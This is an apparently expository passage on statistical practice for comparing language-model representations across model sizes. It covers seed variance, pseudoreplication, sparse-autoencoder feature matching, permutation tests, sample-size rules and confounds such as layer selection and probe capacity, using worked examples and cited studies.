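If each distance is an overall mean plus a contribution from each of the two runs, treating the pairs as independent makes the estimated variance of the average distance too small by a factor of n − 1, where n is the number of runs. With ten runs, the estimated standard error is a third of what it should be.

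Leaving out one whole run at a time, as *Predictive and feedback signals* did for its 45 pairs, avoids most of this problem. To test the excess distance, a researcher can shuffle the size labels of whole runs, but not of individual pairs. Ding and colleagues had the same problem when they compared 120 representations from only ten BERT runs. They reported no significance tests for that comparison because any p-value that assumed independence would be invalid. The 204 vision–language pairs also overlap heavily, because many of them share models.

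### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Some studies compare models by the features they contain rather than by one overall score. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers treat each direction as a feature and try to interpret it. The autoencoder also has a random seed, and the variation this seed causes is measurement noise.

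Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the activations of one language model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the starting weights. They then matched the features of each pair one-to-one to maximize total similarity, once using the vectors that detect the features and once using the vectors that write them back. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

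Autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. Those trained on Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features each, shared 42%. Training more autoencoders on Pythia raised the proportion of matched features only slowly. With nine, about 35% of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were interpretable.

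The drop from 42% to 30% doesn't show that larger language models have less stable features, because the Llama dictionary was also four times as large. Paulo and Belrose found in Pythia-160M that a larger dictionary reduces the overlap by itself. An older autoencoder design also gave more stable features than a newer one.

Suppose a study trains one autoencoder on a small model and one on a large model and finds that 30% of their features match. The models could differ a great deal or hardly at all, because two autoencoders trained on the same model might match no better. To tell which, the study would need several training runs per model size and at least two autoencoders per run. It would also have to match features by the inputs that activate them, since the feature vectors have different numbers of entries in the two models.

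### Features that match after a rotation

*Features of SAEs are universal* (McCann, 2026), a forum post that has not been peer reviewed, applies an autoencoder trained on one run to the activations of another, using nine seeds of Pythia-70M and a tiny toy model. It scores the reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the average vector, and negative for anything worse.

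The autoencoder failed when applied directly to another run, with negative scores at every internal layer from the second block onwards. When McCann rotated the second run's activations to fit the first run's as closely as possible, the scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. This is consistent with the large angles between probe directions in the MultiBERTs runs.

The post's control weakens the claim that the features match. Random noise with the same mean and correlations as the real activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98, so a high score doesn't require the same features. A rotation that aligns the directions of largest variance might be enough, and CKA depends mainly on those same directions. The rotation also has about 131,000 adjustable values in 512 dimensions, so a fair test needs inputs that weren't used to fit it.

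The post also reports that the dictionaries of different runs matched closely before any rotation, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. This is hard to reconcile with the rotation, because if the runs' coordinates differed by a random rotation, the best match among 100,000 directions would have a cosine of only about 0.2. One possible explanation is that all the autoencoders started from the same random weights and stayed close to them. Paulo and Belrose suspect that another team's matches have a similar cause, because every autoencoder in the collection that team used had the same seed. Retraining the nine autoencoders from nine different seeds would show whether this explanation is right.

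All nine Pythia runs are also the same size, so the post has no evidence about width. Testing the effect of width would require doing the same fit between 70M and 410M runs, with fits between same-size runs as the baseline.

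## Scale claims that rest on one run per size

Measuring an excess distance takes at least two runs at each size, but many recent studies of scale have only one. How fragile their conclusions are depends largely on how many sizes they cover and whether anyone else has trained repeated runs at some of those sizes.

### Alignment with the output layer in seven Pythia models

Xu's *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (May 2026) argues that small models lose a kind of internal organisation that large models keep. The argument concerns the unembedding, the matrix that turns a model's final activation vector into a score for every possible next token. Xu tested whether the distances between a layer's activation vectors match the subspace that the unembedding reads from more closely than they match random subspaces of the same size.

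At the best layer, all seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and three models from other families showed alignment with the unembedding. In late layers, the alignment faded during training in models with vectors of up to 1,024 numbers, even while the loss kept improving, but it lasted in models with vectors of 2,048 numbers or more. Xu traced the fading to a few dominant directions that drift away from the unembedding's subspace, and removing them restored the alignment.

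The peak z-scores, from 9 to 24, look overwhelming. But they measure the distance from the average random subspace in units of the spread among random subspaces, all within one trained model. They leave little doubt that these particular models have the alignment, and they carry no information about what another seed would give. (The spread among random subspaces may also shrink as vectors get longer, so the same alignment could earn a higher z-score in a wider model.)

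The evidence for an effect of size comes from seven Pythia runs, in which the three narrow models lost the alignment and the four wide ones kept it. If size made no difference and three of the seven runs happened to lose it, the chance that they would be the three smallest is 1 in 35, or 2.9%. That chance doubles to 5.7% if the reverse pattern would also have counted as a finding. This is moderate evidence, and the calculation doesn't account for the choice of layers or of what counts as losing the alignment. One of the three narrow runs is the original 160M model, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues excluded because of its high loss.

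Depth alone can't explain the split, because the 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers and fall on opposite sides of it. Training settings such as batch size might explain it. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) shows that batch size changes the effective rank of the unembedding, which is roughly the number of directions the unembedding uses. Pythia uses the same batch size for every model, and that batch size may suit some model sizes better than others.

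Checking the claim would take little compute, because PolyPythias has ten runs, with checkpoints, of each of the three narrow sizes (70M, 160M and 410M). If all 30 runs lost the alignment, it would be very hard to attribute the four wide runs' keeping it to chance, since Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 1 in 46,376. If only 18 of the 30 lost it, p would be about 0.04. Repeated runs of the narrow models could therefore largely settle the matter, even though nobody has repeated the four wide Pythia models. This works because the claim is about an outcome that each run either shows or doesn't. A claim about an average would also need an estimate of the spread among wide models.

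*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tests one of its findings across seeds. During part of training, Pythia models score below chance on a task with a repeated name because they prefer the wrong name. Across nine PolyPythias runs at 160M, the lowest accuracy ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%, below chance every time. Replacing the second occurrence of the repeated name with a different name also shifted the models' preference in the expected direction in all nine runs. The dip is therefore consistent at this size, though its depth varies widely between seeds. The nine accuracies have a standard deviation of 7 points, so if the spread were the same at another size, one run at each size would have to differ by about 20 points before seed variation became an unlikely explanation.

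Xu has since rewritten the paper as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026). The main text no longer makes the claim about scale, though that doesn't show the claim was wrong. It now reports that the prediction changes several times as much after a change along the directions the unembedding amplifies least as after a random change of the same length. This holds in all ten models tested, so it can't be the result of one unusual run. Xu also warns that comparing representations by distance can miss differences that affect predictions. That is a reason for caution about the original measure, which also starts from distances.

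### No trend across five Qwen3 models

A study that finds no effect of size has the same problem, although it is easier to overlook. Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote documents that switch between English and German every three sentences and change topic every four. Each sentence then has two timers: the number of sentences since the last switch of language, and the number since the last change of topic. The question was whether a model's activations combine the two by simple addition:

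> average vector for timer values a and b = overall mean + contribution of a + contribution of b + interaction

With three values for each timer, there are nine average vectors. The interaction residual is the share of the variation among these vectors that the last term explains. It would be zero if the contributions simply added up, and it is about 50% when the timer labels are shuffled. For the second measure, Zhang and Marin-Llobet located the plane that encodes a timer in each half of the documents and measured the angle between the two planes.

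| Qwen3 size | Interaction residual | Angle, language timer | Angle, topic timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 12.1 ± 1.7% | 17.2° | 58.7° |
| 1.7B | 14.6 ± 2.1% | 22.2° | 51.7° |
| 4B | 15.9 ± 2.4% | 27.0° | 51.7° |
| 8B | 13.3 ± 2.1% | 19.7° | 53.4° |
| 14B | 12.7 ± 2.0% | 20.2° | 41.1° |

Each row is one released model, and the ± figures are standard errors from resampling the documents.

Zhang and Marin-Llobet conclude that the organisation persists across sizes. This conclusion holds even with one run per size, because all five residuals are far below 50% and all five language angles are far below the 84° to 86° that shuffled labels give. Seed variation would have to be very large to produce such results in all five cases.

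They also report that neither the residual nor the language angle changes monotonically with size, with rank correlations of +0.10 and +0.20. This is correct for these five models, but it isn't evidence that size has no effect. With five sizes, only a perfect ordering gives a two-sided p-value below 5% (a correlation of 0.9 gives 8.3%), and real trends often fail to produce one. Even if the mean rose by a full seed standard deviation at every step, any two neighbouring sizes would be in the wrong order 24% of the time.

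With one run per model size, seed variance can hide a trend as easily as it can create one. Suppose the mean residual rises from 11% in the smallest model to 15% in the largest, but the small model's run is 1.5 points above its mean and the large model's run is 1.5 points below. The measured residuals would be 12.5% and 13.5%, which most readers would call flat.

A straight line fitted to the five published residuals across the five steps shows a total change of almost exactly zero. Using the scatter around the line to estimate noise gives a 95% interval from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 7 points. The average residual is under 14%, so the data are compatible with the interaction either halving or growing by half between 0.6B and 14B. If repeated runs had shown that seeds and measurement together have a standard deviation of 1 point, the interval would be only ±2.5 points, and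 the same residuals would support a useful claim that size has little effect.

The paper makes one comparison at a fixed size. Qwen3-1.7B has a residual of 12.8%, and its Base version, the same model before its later training on instructions, has 7.5%. This 5.3-point gap is wider than the 3.8-point range across the five sizes. The two versions share their pretraining, so the gap is not a seed baseline. The estimator also differs from the one in the table above, and part of the gap is measurement noise. Zhang and Marin-Llobet calculated that if the contributions added perfectly, the residual would still be 6.0% for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.1% for Base. Subtracting these values leaves 6.8% and 4.4%. The comparison across sizes has no such correction, so some of its differences might reflect how cleanly each model encodes the timers rather than how it combines them.

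The topic timer's angle falls from 58.7° to 41.1°, and its rank correlation with size, −0.67, is stronger than either of the reported correlations. A correlation at least that strong would turn up by chance about 27% of the time, so it isn't evidence of a trend. But a summary that mentioned only this measure would have given readers the impression that there was one.

### Ninety-six points from six runs

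Testing a trend on new texts is a sensible precaution, but it can be mistaken for replication. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports that larger Pythia models produce words closer to those people produce. The plot shows 16 points for each of six model sizes. The trend appeared again at 640 word positions in five narratives new to the study.

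The new narratives make it unlikely that the trend depends on a lucky choice of texts, but the same six models processed them, so they add no training runs. The sample size for a claim about scale is still six, and treating the 96 points as independent would be pseudoreplication.

Some claims about scale are claims about variation between runs. *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (2026) compares the geometry of Pythia models with recordings of brain activity. The curvature of the representations was negatively associated with their match to the brain, but this effect was consistent only in larger models such as Pythia-1B. The paper infers that "scale stabilizes the model's geometric regime" and that larger models are more likely to reach a brain-like state. A single run per size can't show how likely that is, because the likelihood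 is the share of runs that reach the state. An effect can also be statistically significant at one size and not at another even if its strength differs little between them.

### What a perfectly ordered trend can show

Single runs have a better defence than these examples suggest, and it requires no estimate of the seed standard deviation. Suppose that size has no effect and that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the size labels would leave every outcome equally probable. Then every ordering of the scores is equally likely. With k sizes there are k! orderings, of which one rises all the way and one falls all the way:

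> chance of a perfectly ordered trend = 2 ÷ k!

| Number of sizes | Either direction | Direction predicted in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 0.28% | 0.14% |

The scores don't have to be normally distributed, and measurement noise doesn't weaken the argument if it affects all sizes alike. A perfect ordering of five single runs is therefore evidence that seeds don't explain everything. If the six averages in the information-geometry study rise with every increase in size, the trend is quite convincing on this argument alone. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026), however, bases its claim that scale "restructures" reasoning on only two sizes, where any difference counts as a perfect ordering.

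A second model family can strengthen the evidence for a trend that rests on one run per size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* reports that the layer where probes most easily detect information about whether a model is being tested moves from late to early as models grow, in both Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. If size had no effect, the chance that a family with four sizes and another with three would both be perfectly ordered in the same direction would be 2 ÷ (4! × 3!), or 1.4%, which is lower than either family could reach alone.

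The argument uses only the order of the scores, so accuracies of 70.0, 70.1, 70.2, 70.3 and 70.4% give the same 1.7% as accuracies of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. It can't support a claim that something changes abruptly between two particular sizes, or show which aspect of size is responsible for the order. For example, the similarity scores that Gröger and colleagues found to rise with vector length would be perfectly ordered whatever the models had learned.

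Exchangeability also requires scores at every size to have the same distribution, not just the same mean. Suppose, as an extreme case, that five sizes have the same mean, but the spread at each size is tiny compared with the spread at the next smaller one. The smallest model's score will lie either below all the others or above all of them, with equal probability. The same is true of the second smallest relative to the remaining three, and so on. The ordering is perfect if all four of these comparisons go the same way, which happens 12.5% of the time. Seed variance that falls gently with size, as it does for next-token predictions, would raise the probability of a perfect ordering above 1.7% by much less.

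Failed runs break exchangeability if they are more common at some sizes than at others. Both failed PolyPythias runs are at 410M. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracks how much each kind of training text contributes at different stages. It compared ordinary runs at 160M and 410M and found similar patterns, but seed 3 at 410M had a qualitatively different one. A researcher with only that run at 410M would have had a misleading point in the middle of the trend.

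Probably the most common problem is that a study can choose which of many measures or layers to report. A study that examines ten independent measures has a 15% chance of finding at least one that rises or falls at every step across five sizes, even if size has no effect. With 24 measures, the chance is 33%. Scanning 24 layers of one model raises the chance by less, because neighbouring layers are far from independent. The choice of layer can also change the result a great deal. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measured how closely the distances between tokens resemble distances along a tree. It found most of the visible effect of scale in the first few layers and near the output, while the models looked much the same in between.

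Results about the best layer need extra care because the best layer can change easily when several layers score almost equally well. The strongest word-sense head was in layer 3 in some of Rivière and Trott's 14M runs and layer 4 in others. The best layer for evaluation awareness might shift much more than that between model sizes, but its standard deviation across seeds is unknown.

### Repeated runs above 410 million parameters

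The largest models with a published seed baseline for ordinary benchmarks are ten that Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained for *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. All ten have the architecture of Llama 2 7B and were trained on 210 billion tokens each, in the same order, so only their initial weights differed. Madaan, Singh and colleagues saved 21 checkpoints of each model, but the runs are unreleased.

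| Benchmark | Mean score | Seed standard deviation | Standard error from the choice of test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.1% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| ARC-Challenge | 39.7% | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| TriviaQA | 42.7% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| MMLU | 25.9% | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| HumanEval | 11.9% | 1.11 | 2.03 |

The seed figures are averages over the 21 checkpoints. Madaan and colleagues observe that they are generally well below the 95% confidence interval for a single model. That comparison slightly understates the relative size of the seed error, because the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. The last column divides the interval by 1.96 to put both sources of error on the same scale, and the seed then contributes more than the test items on 5 of the 14 benchmark versions in the study. Error bars based only on test items can therefore leave out the larger source of error at 7 billion parameters.

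The study did not examine probes, geometry or attention heads, so it gives no direct baseline for claims about representations. It may also understate the effect of a seed, because every run used the same data order. Fixing the data order made little difference in the character-level models of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, but in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, data order seemed to matter somewhat more than the initial weights.

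A few other sets exist. *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, a 2026 talk by Smith, Reddy and Schwab, describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model and variants that differ in their initial weights, data order or subset of the data. The variants' output distributions differ but become more alike over training, which resembles the last phase that Fehlauer and colleagues found in the larger PolyPythias models. The abstract does not give the number of runs. *Physics of Language Models* reports benchmarks and prediction loss for its eight 1.3-billion-parameter runs. The Delphi family, with three seeds per size up to 9.7 billion parameters, is the most interesting of these sets for questions about size, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared only its predictions.

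### Carrying seed variance upward

Almost nobody can afford ten runs of a large model. One substitute is to measure the seed standard deviation at 160M parameters and apply it at 7B, which is fairly safe for next-token predictions. Disagreement between runs generally falls with size, so the small-model figure should overestimate the variation at 7B.

Benchmark scores are less predictable. Madaan and colleagues found that seed variance stayed roughly constant as scores improved, and suggest that their estimates "may extrapolate well" to longer training. Their MMLU results show how that extrapolation could fail. The ten 7B runs were still scoring near chance after 210 billion tokens, so the standard deviation of 0.57 describes variation between models that had not learned the task. A separate 13B run improved suddenly at around 800 billion tokens. If ten runs made that jump at different times,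 at some point half might score 25% and half 45%, a standard deviation of about 10 points. A baseline from before the jump would be too small by a factor of almost 20. Similarly, a baseline measured at one model size could be too small for another on any task where some runs succeed and others fail.

For representations, there isn't yet a trend to extrapolate. It seems unlikely that training erases the seed's influence. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the prediction biases a model has before training as a lasting fingerprint, which can link a trained model to its initial weights. But a detectable trace might have no effect on a probe's accuracy, so this doesn't settle how large the seed standard deviation is.

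Even when the seed variance is unknown, we can calculate how large it would have to be to overturn a result. Suppose a single 410M run and a single 6.9B run differ by 6 points on some probe, and repeated runs at 410M have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Seeds alone would produce a gap that large more than 5% of the time only if the standard deviation at 6.9B were at least 3 points, six times that at 410M. A sixfold increase would be surprising for a measure that changes smoothly with size, but two failed runs out of ten raised the standard deviation of benchmark accuracy at 410M about tenfold. The 6-point gap is therefore convincing only if there is good reason to think that the 6.9B run trained normally.

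## Designing a comparison across sizes

Take a researcher who can train several runs at each of two sizes and wants to know whether a part-of-speech probe does better on the larger model. The decisions come in this order:

1. State the quantity. It could be "mean probe accuracy over all seeds at 410M, minus the same mean at 160M, at the last checkpoint, using a mix of all layers". The researcher should also say whether the claim covers only the words in the test set or words like them in general.
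2. Choose the number of runs at each size, starting from the smallest difference that would matter.
3. Train several probes on each run, each from its own probe seed, and average them into one score per run.
4. Test every probe on the same words at both sizes.
5. Fix the analysis before any results exist, including the statistical test, the rule for excluding failed runs and the number of comparisons.

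Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, followed a plan fixed in advance to compare small networks that learn to fetch a ball in a grid world. Under the plan, one network would count as better than another only if the gap was at least 15 percentage points. The measured gap was 3.3 points, with a corrected p-value of 0.041. Many papers would have reported that as a positive result, but under the plan it counted as unsupported. A fixed plan also stops a researcher from adding runs one at a time until p drops below 0.05, which gives false positives more than 5% of the time.

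### The variance of a difference in means

The error in the measured difference has three sources:

> variance of difference = S_A/n_A + S_B/n_B + P_A/(n_A × m) + P_B/(n_B × m) + G/k

S is the seed variance at each size, and n is the number of runs. P is the variance between probes trained on the same run, and m is the number of probes per run. In the last term, G measures how much the gap between the two sizes varies across test items (here, words), and k is the number of words.

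Suppose that both sizes have a seed standard deviation of 0.010 and a probe standard deviation of 0.005, that G is 0.01, and that the researcher starts with five runs per size, five probes per run and 1,000 words:

| Design | Seed part | Probe part | Item part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting design | 0.000040 | 0.000002 | 0.000010 | 0.0072 |
| 50 probes per run | 0.000040 | 0.0000002 | 0.000010 | 0.0071 |
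| 10,000 words | 0.000040 | 0.000002 | 0.000001 | 0.0066 |
| 10 runs per size | 0.000020 | 0.000001 | 0.000010 | 0.0056 |
| 100 runs per size | 0.000002 | 0.0000001 | 0.000010 | 0.0035 |

Adding 45 probes per run barely reduces the standard error. Doubling the runs helps most, but no number of runs can bring the standard error below 0.0032, because adding runs doesn't reduce the error that comes from the items. With 1,000 words and unlimited runs, a study would still detect a true gap of half a point only about a third of the time.

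The item part belongs in the formula only if the claim extends beyond these 1,000 words. A wider claim can require many more seeds. In Reveron-Fonseca, estimating the gap between two kinds of network to within 5 points took 21 seeds for the 64 maps in the test set, but 178 seeds for maps in general. Adding maps would be more efficient than adding that many seeds.

Using the same test words at both sizes keeps G small because the difficulty a word has at both sizes cancels out of the difference. The BERT figures from Zhong and colleagues imply a G of about 0.01 for BASE against LARGE on MNLI. If each size had its own test items, the variation in difficulty would count separately for each, and the numerator would be about 0.18.

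Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that pairing and averaging also make much smaller differences between released models detectable. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to reach significance if the analysis ignores that they answered the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging several answers to each problem lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

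Words from the same sentence aren't independent, so the number of words, k, overstates the effective size of the test set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between related items. A bootstrap like the one introduced with MultiBERTs can also account for it by resampling whole sentences.

### A worked example with five runs per size

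These accuracies are invented. Each is the average of five probes on one run:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size A | 0.712 | 0.700 | 0.721 | 0.694 | 0.708 | 0.707 | 0.0105 |
| Size B | 0.726 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.718 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.0096 |

The means differ by 0.015. Both standard deviations are about 0.010, so the standardised size difference is about 1.5.

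The spread between the five scores at each size already contains the seed variance and what is left of the probe noise, so the researcher doesn't need to estimate the two separately:

> standard error = √(0.0105²/5 + 0.0096²/5) = 0.0064

Dividing the difference of 0.015 by the unrounded standard error gives t = 2.36. Welch's test, which doesn't assume that the two sizes have equal spread, gives 7.9 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.046. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.000 to 0.030. The larger size probably does better, by an amount that could be anywhere from negligible to three seed standard deviations.

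A study with one run per size would have produced only one of the 25 possible pairs. The differences across the 25 pairs range from −0.012 to +0.041, and in 3 of them the smaller model scores higher. Someone who happened to train the pair with the largest difference would report a gain nearly three times the difference in means.

The interval above applies to the words in the test set. If the set had 1,000 words and G were 0.01, extending the claim to other words would raise the standard error to 0.0071. The interval would then run from −0.0004 to 0.0304, which just includes zero.

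A permutation test needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It pools the ten scores and considers all 252 ways of labelling five of them "B". In 7 of the 252, the B scores exceed the A scores by at least as much as in the actual labelling, so the one-sided p-value is 7/252, or 0.028. Counting equally large differences in the other direction doubles it to 0.056.

Welch's test gives a p-value just below the usual threshold, and the permutation test gives one just above it. Both tests use the same evidence, which is moderate. But a researcher who could choose the test after seeing the results would probably choose Welch's, and one who could choose the direction of a one-sided test after seeing them would report 0.028.

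### How many runs per size

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, offers a rule that is easy to remember:

> runs per size ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Here d is the true standardised size difference. With this many runs in each group, a two-sided test at the 5% level should detect the difference in about 80% of studies. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* derives the 16 by rounding 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from the 5% level, the 0.84 from the 80% detection rate, and the 2 from comparing two noisy means.

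The rule treats the seed standard deviation as known, which makes it too optimistic for small groups. Lehr's own table puts the real power at 76% when the rule calls for 10 per group and 72% when it calls for 6. The CBU statistics Wiki's *A quick guide to choice of sample sizes for Cohen's effect sizes* gives a version by Dunlap and Myers that adds two to each group:

| Standardised size difference | 16 ÷ d², rounded up | Approximate power | 16 ÷ d² + 2, rounded up | Approximate power |
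|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 80% | 66 | 81% |
| 1 | 16 | 78% | 18 | 83% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 80% | 10 | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 65% | 6 | 88% |

If the true difference in the worked example were 1.5 seed standard deviations, five runs per size would have detected it only about 55% of the time. Low power also tends to exaggerate the differences that reach significance. With five runs per size, the measured difference must be at least about 1.46 seed standard deviations to be significant, so if the true difference is 1, every significant result in the correct direction overstates it by nearly half or more.

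The rule requires an estimate of the seed standard deviation, and a small pilot gives a very poor one. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three fine-tuning runs gave an estimate of 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. For a true gap of 5 points, the rule gives 13 runs per group at that estimate, 4 at the lower end of the interval and 491 at the upper end. Using the standard deviation from a public suite with ten seeds, measured with the same probe, would be safer than relying on a pilot of three, even if the model sizes don't match exactly.

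The choice of measure can matter more than any of this. Reveron-Fonseca needed 11 seeds to detect a 10-point gap in the networks' success rate, but 93 to detect a 10-point gap in the share of runs that had learned the task, which was a yes-or-no verdict on each run. Most of the noise in that verdict came from the evaluation. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the same saved networks, the verdict changed for 8 of 30 runs. A claim such as "this run has a duplicate-token head" could be just as fragile if many runs score near the threshold. Recording how strongly each run's best head detects repeated words would keep information that is lost in a yes-or-no verdict.

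### The smallest p-value that a few runs can give

A permutation test can't return a p-value smaller than one divided by the number of ways to assign the labels:

| Runs per size | Ways to assign labels | Smallest one-sided p | Smallest p if direction is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

The last column applies to two-sided tests and to any statistic that stays the same when the two size labels are swapped, such as the excess distance between the representations of two sizes. Each labelling of the runs then has a swapped version with the same value, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20 with three runs per size and 2/252 with five. A study of geometry therefore needs at least four runs per size for this test to reach 5%.

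A t-test can give a far lower p-value than a permutation test, but only by assuming that the scores are normally distributed. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* compares a new architecture with one of its baselines using three seeds each, and reports a one-sided p of 0.0017 for a gap of 0.0153 in loss. A permutation test on the same six runs could not give a p below 0.05. The normal assumption is reasonable for loss, which varies little and smoothly between ordinary runs, but not for a measure on which some runs fail outright.

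Making several comparisons further increases the number of runs needed. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) makes six comparisons with three seeds per condition. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons, lowers the threshold for each to 0.0083. Two of the six remain significant in the paper after this correction. A permutation test could not have reached that threshold with three runs per group. With five, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.0079, which is just low enough.

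### More than two sizes

With several sizes, the simplest analysis is a regression with one point per run, so five sizes with ten runs each give 50 points. The researcher fits a line to accuracy against the base-10 logarithm of parameter count. The slope is the change in accuracy for each tenfold increase in parameters.

A mixed model does the same job while keeping every probe's score:

> score = intercept + slope × log₁₀(size) + deviation of the run + deviation of the probe

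A mixed model treats the run deviations as random draws and estimates their variance along with the slope. If every run has the same number of probes, the slope is the same as in a regression on the run averages. The mixed model is more useful when the data are uneven, such as when some runs are missing checkpoints. It can also include a deviation for each word and let the effect of size vary between words, which brings G into the same analysis.

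Leaving out the run term is pseudoreplication. In the starting design above, treating all 25 probes at each size as independent would underestimate the combined seed and probe error as 0.0032 instead of 0.0065.

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) continued training from saved checkpoints. Their 312 continuations came from only 27 original runs, so their model gives each original run its own random intercept. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) uses mixed models to split the variance of experimental results into components, then computes a reliability coefficient, which is the variance of interest divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. With few runs, the standard large-sample approximations give p-values that are too small, so the researcher should choose a version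 of the test whose degrees of freedom depend on the number of runs.

Repeated runs also make it possible to check whether a straight line fits the trend. If the averages at each size lie further from the line than seed variance can explain, either the trend is curved or another difference between the models has shifted the averages. In the Pythia models, for example, depth and learning rate change between some sizes but not others.

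Such departures from the line limit how far adding seeds can reduce the uncertainty in a general claim about scale. With the five sizes and ten seeds per size that van der Wal and colleagues released, a seed standard deviation of 0.010 would give the slope a standard error of 0.0027 per tenfold increase in size. Suppose each size also departs from the line by about 0.005 because of its depth, width and learning rate. That adds an error of 0.0043, which even a thousand seeds per size would not reduce. For a claim about how accuracy changes with size in general, the effective sample size is then closer to five than to 50. Reducing the added error would require more sizes or a more consistent recipe across sizes.

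### Differences that more seeds can't remove

In Reveron-Fonseca's first experiment, a network with memory beat a smaller one without memory by 25 points. It was ahead on 29 of 30 seeds and tied on the other. These seeds were enough to show that the gap was real, but running more could not have shown that memory was mostly not the reason for it. The network had mainly used its memory to track time. When Reveron-Fonseca gave a memoryless network of the same size the current time step as an extra input, it succeeded on 91.7% of new maps, against 95.0% for the network with memory.

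Comparisons between model sizes are open to the same mistake, because several things besides the representations change as models grow.

Wider models give probes more parameters. A probe with 1,024 inputs can fit patterns that a probe with 128 inputs can't, regardless of what the language model has learned. One remedy is to reduce both models' activations to the same number of dimensions, choosing the directions on separate text. This discards part of the wider model's information, so the comparison covers only what the remaining dimensions contain.

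Another is a control task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. Each distinct word gets a random label, which stays the same in training and testing, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. The researcher then subtracts the control accuracy from the real one. Suppose real accuracy rises from 0.707 to 0.722 between two sizes and control accuracy rises from 0.310 to 0.322. The difference between them rises only from 0.397 to 0.400, and most of the apparent effect of size is gone. (The subtraction can also go too far, since a larger model may really represent word identity more clearly.)

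Untrained models of each size provide a third check. In Reveron-Fonseca's study, a probe predicted the time step from the memory network's state with an R² of 0.84 after training and 0.52 before. If the score on untrained models also rises with size, that part of the trend does not come from learning. Subtracting the untrained score, or dividing by it, should use one untrained model per seed so that the error estimate includes the variation among untrained models.

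**Picking the best layer inflates scores.** The highest of several noisy scores is usually higher than the true score of the layer it came from, and deeper models have more layers to choose from. If all layers were equally good and each score had independent noise of 0.005, the best score would be too high by 0.006 on average with 6 layers and by 0.010 with 24. Selection alone would then create a gap of about 0.003 (before rounding) between the sizes. Scores from neighbouring layers tend to move together, so the real inflation is usually smaller.

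The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of words and score it on another. Reveron-Fonseca did this with checkpoints, choosing each run's best one on validation maps and then testing it on 64 maps that no run had seen. A deeper model may still have a better best layer, but that would be a real difference between the models. Fixing a relative depth in advance, or using a learned mix of layers, avoids the choice.

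Larger models have lower loss, so a probe may do better on a larger model only because that model predicts text better. If so, the probe would do as well on a small model trained to the same loss. To check, the researcher can compare the final small runs with earlier checkpoints of the large runs that have the same loss on held-out text.

Marosi and Antal compared all their models at equal loss. They removed the training signal for individual skills, such as how to respond to check in chess, and measured how much the model learned about the skill from the rest of the training data, relative to what it learned from the skill's own examples. In chess, that ratio fell from about 0.15 to about 0.014 as the loss fell from 2.8 to 1.85, but it showed no trend with size at equal loss. Comparing only finished models would probably have shown a steep decline with size, because larger models finish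 at a lower loss.

Matching on loss, however, tests only whether size affects representations beyond its effect on prediction, and for many purposes people want to know the total effect. The matched checkpoints also come from different stages of training. A 410M Pythia model reaches the final loss of a 14M one early in its run, while its representations are still changing quickly. Reporting both comparisons is better than choosing one.

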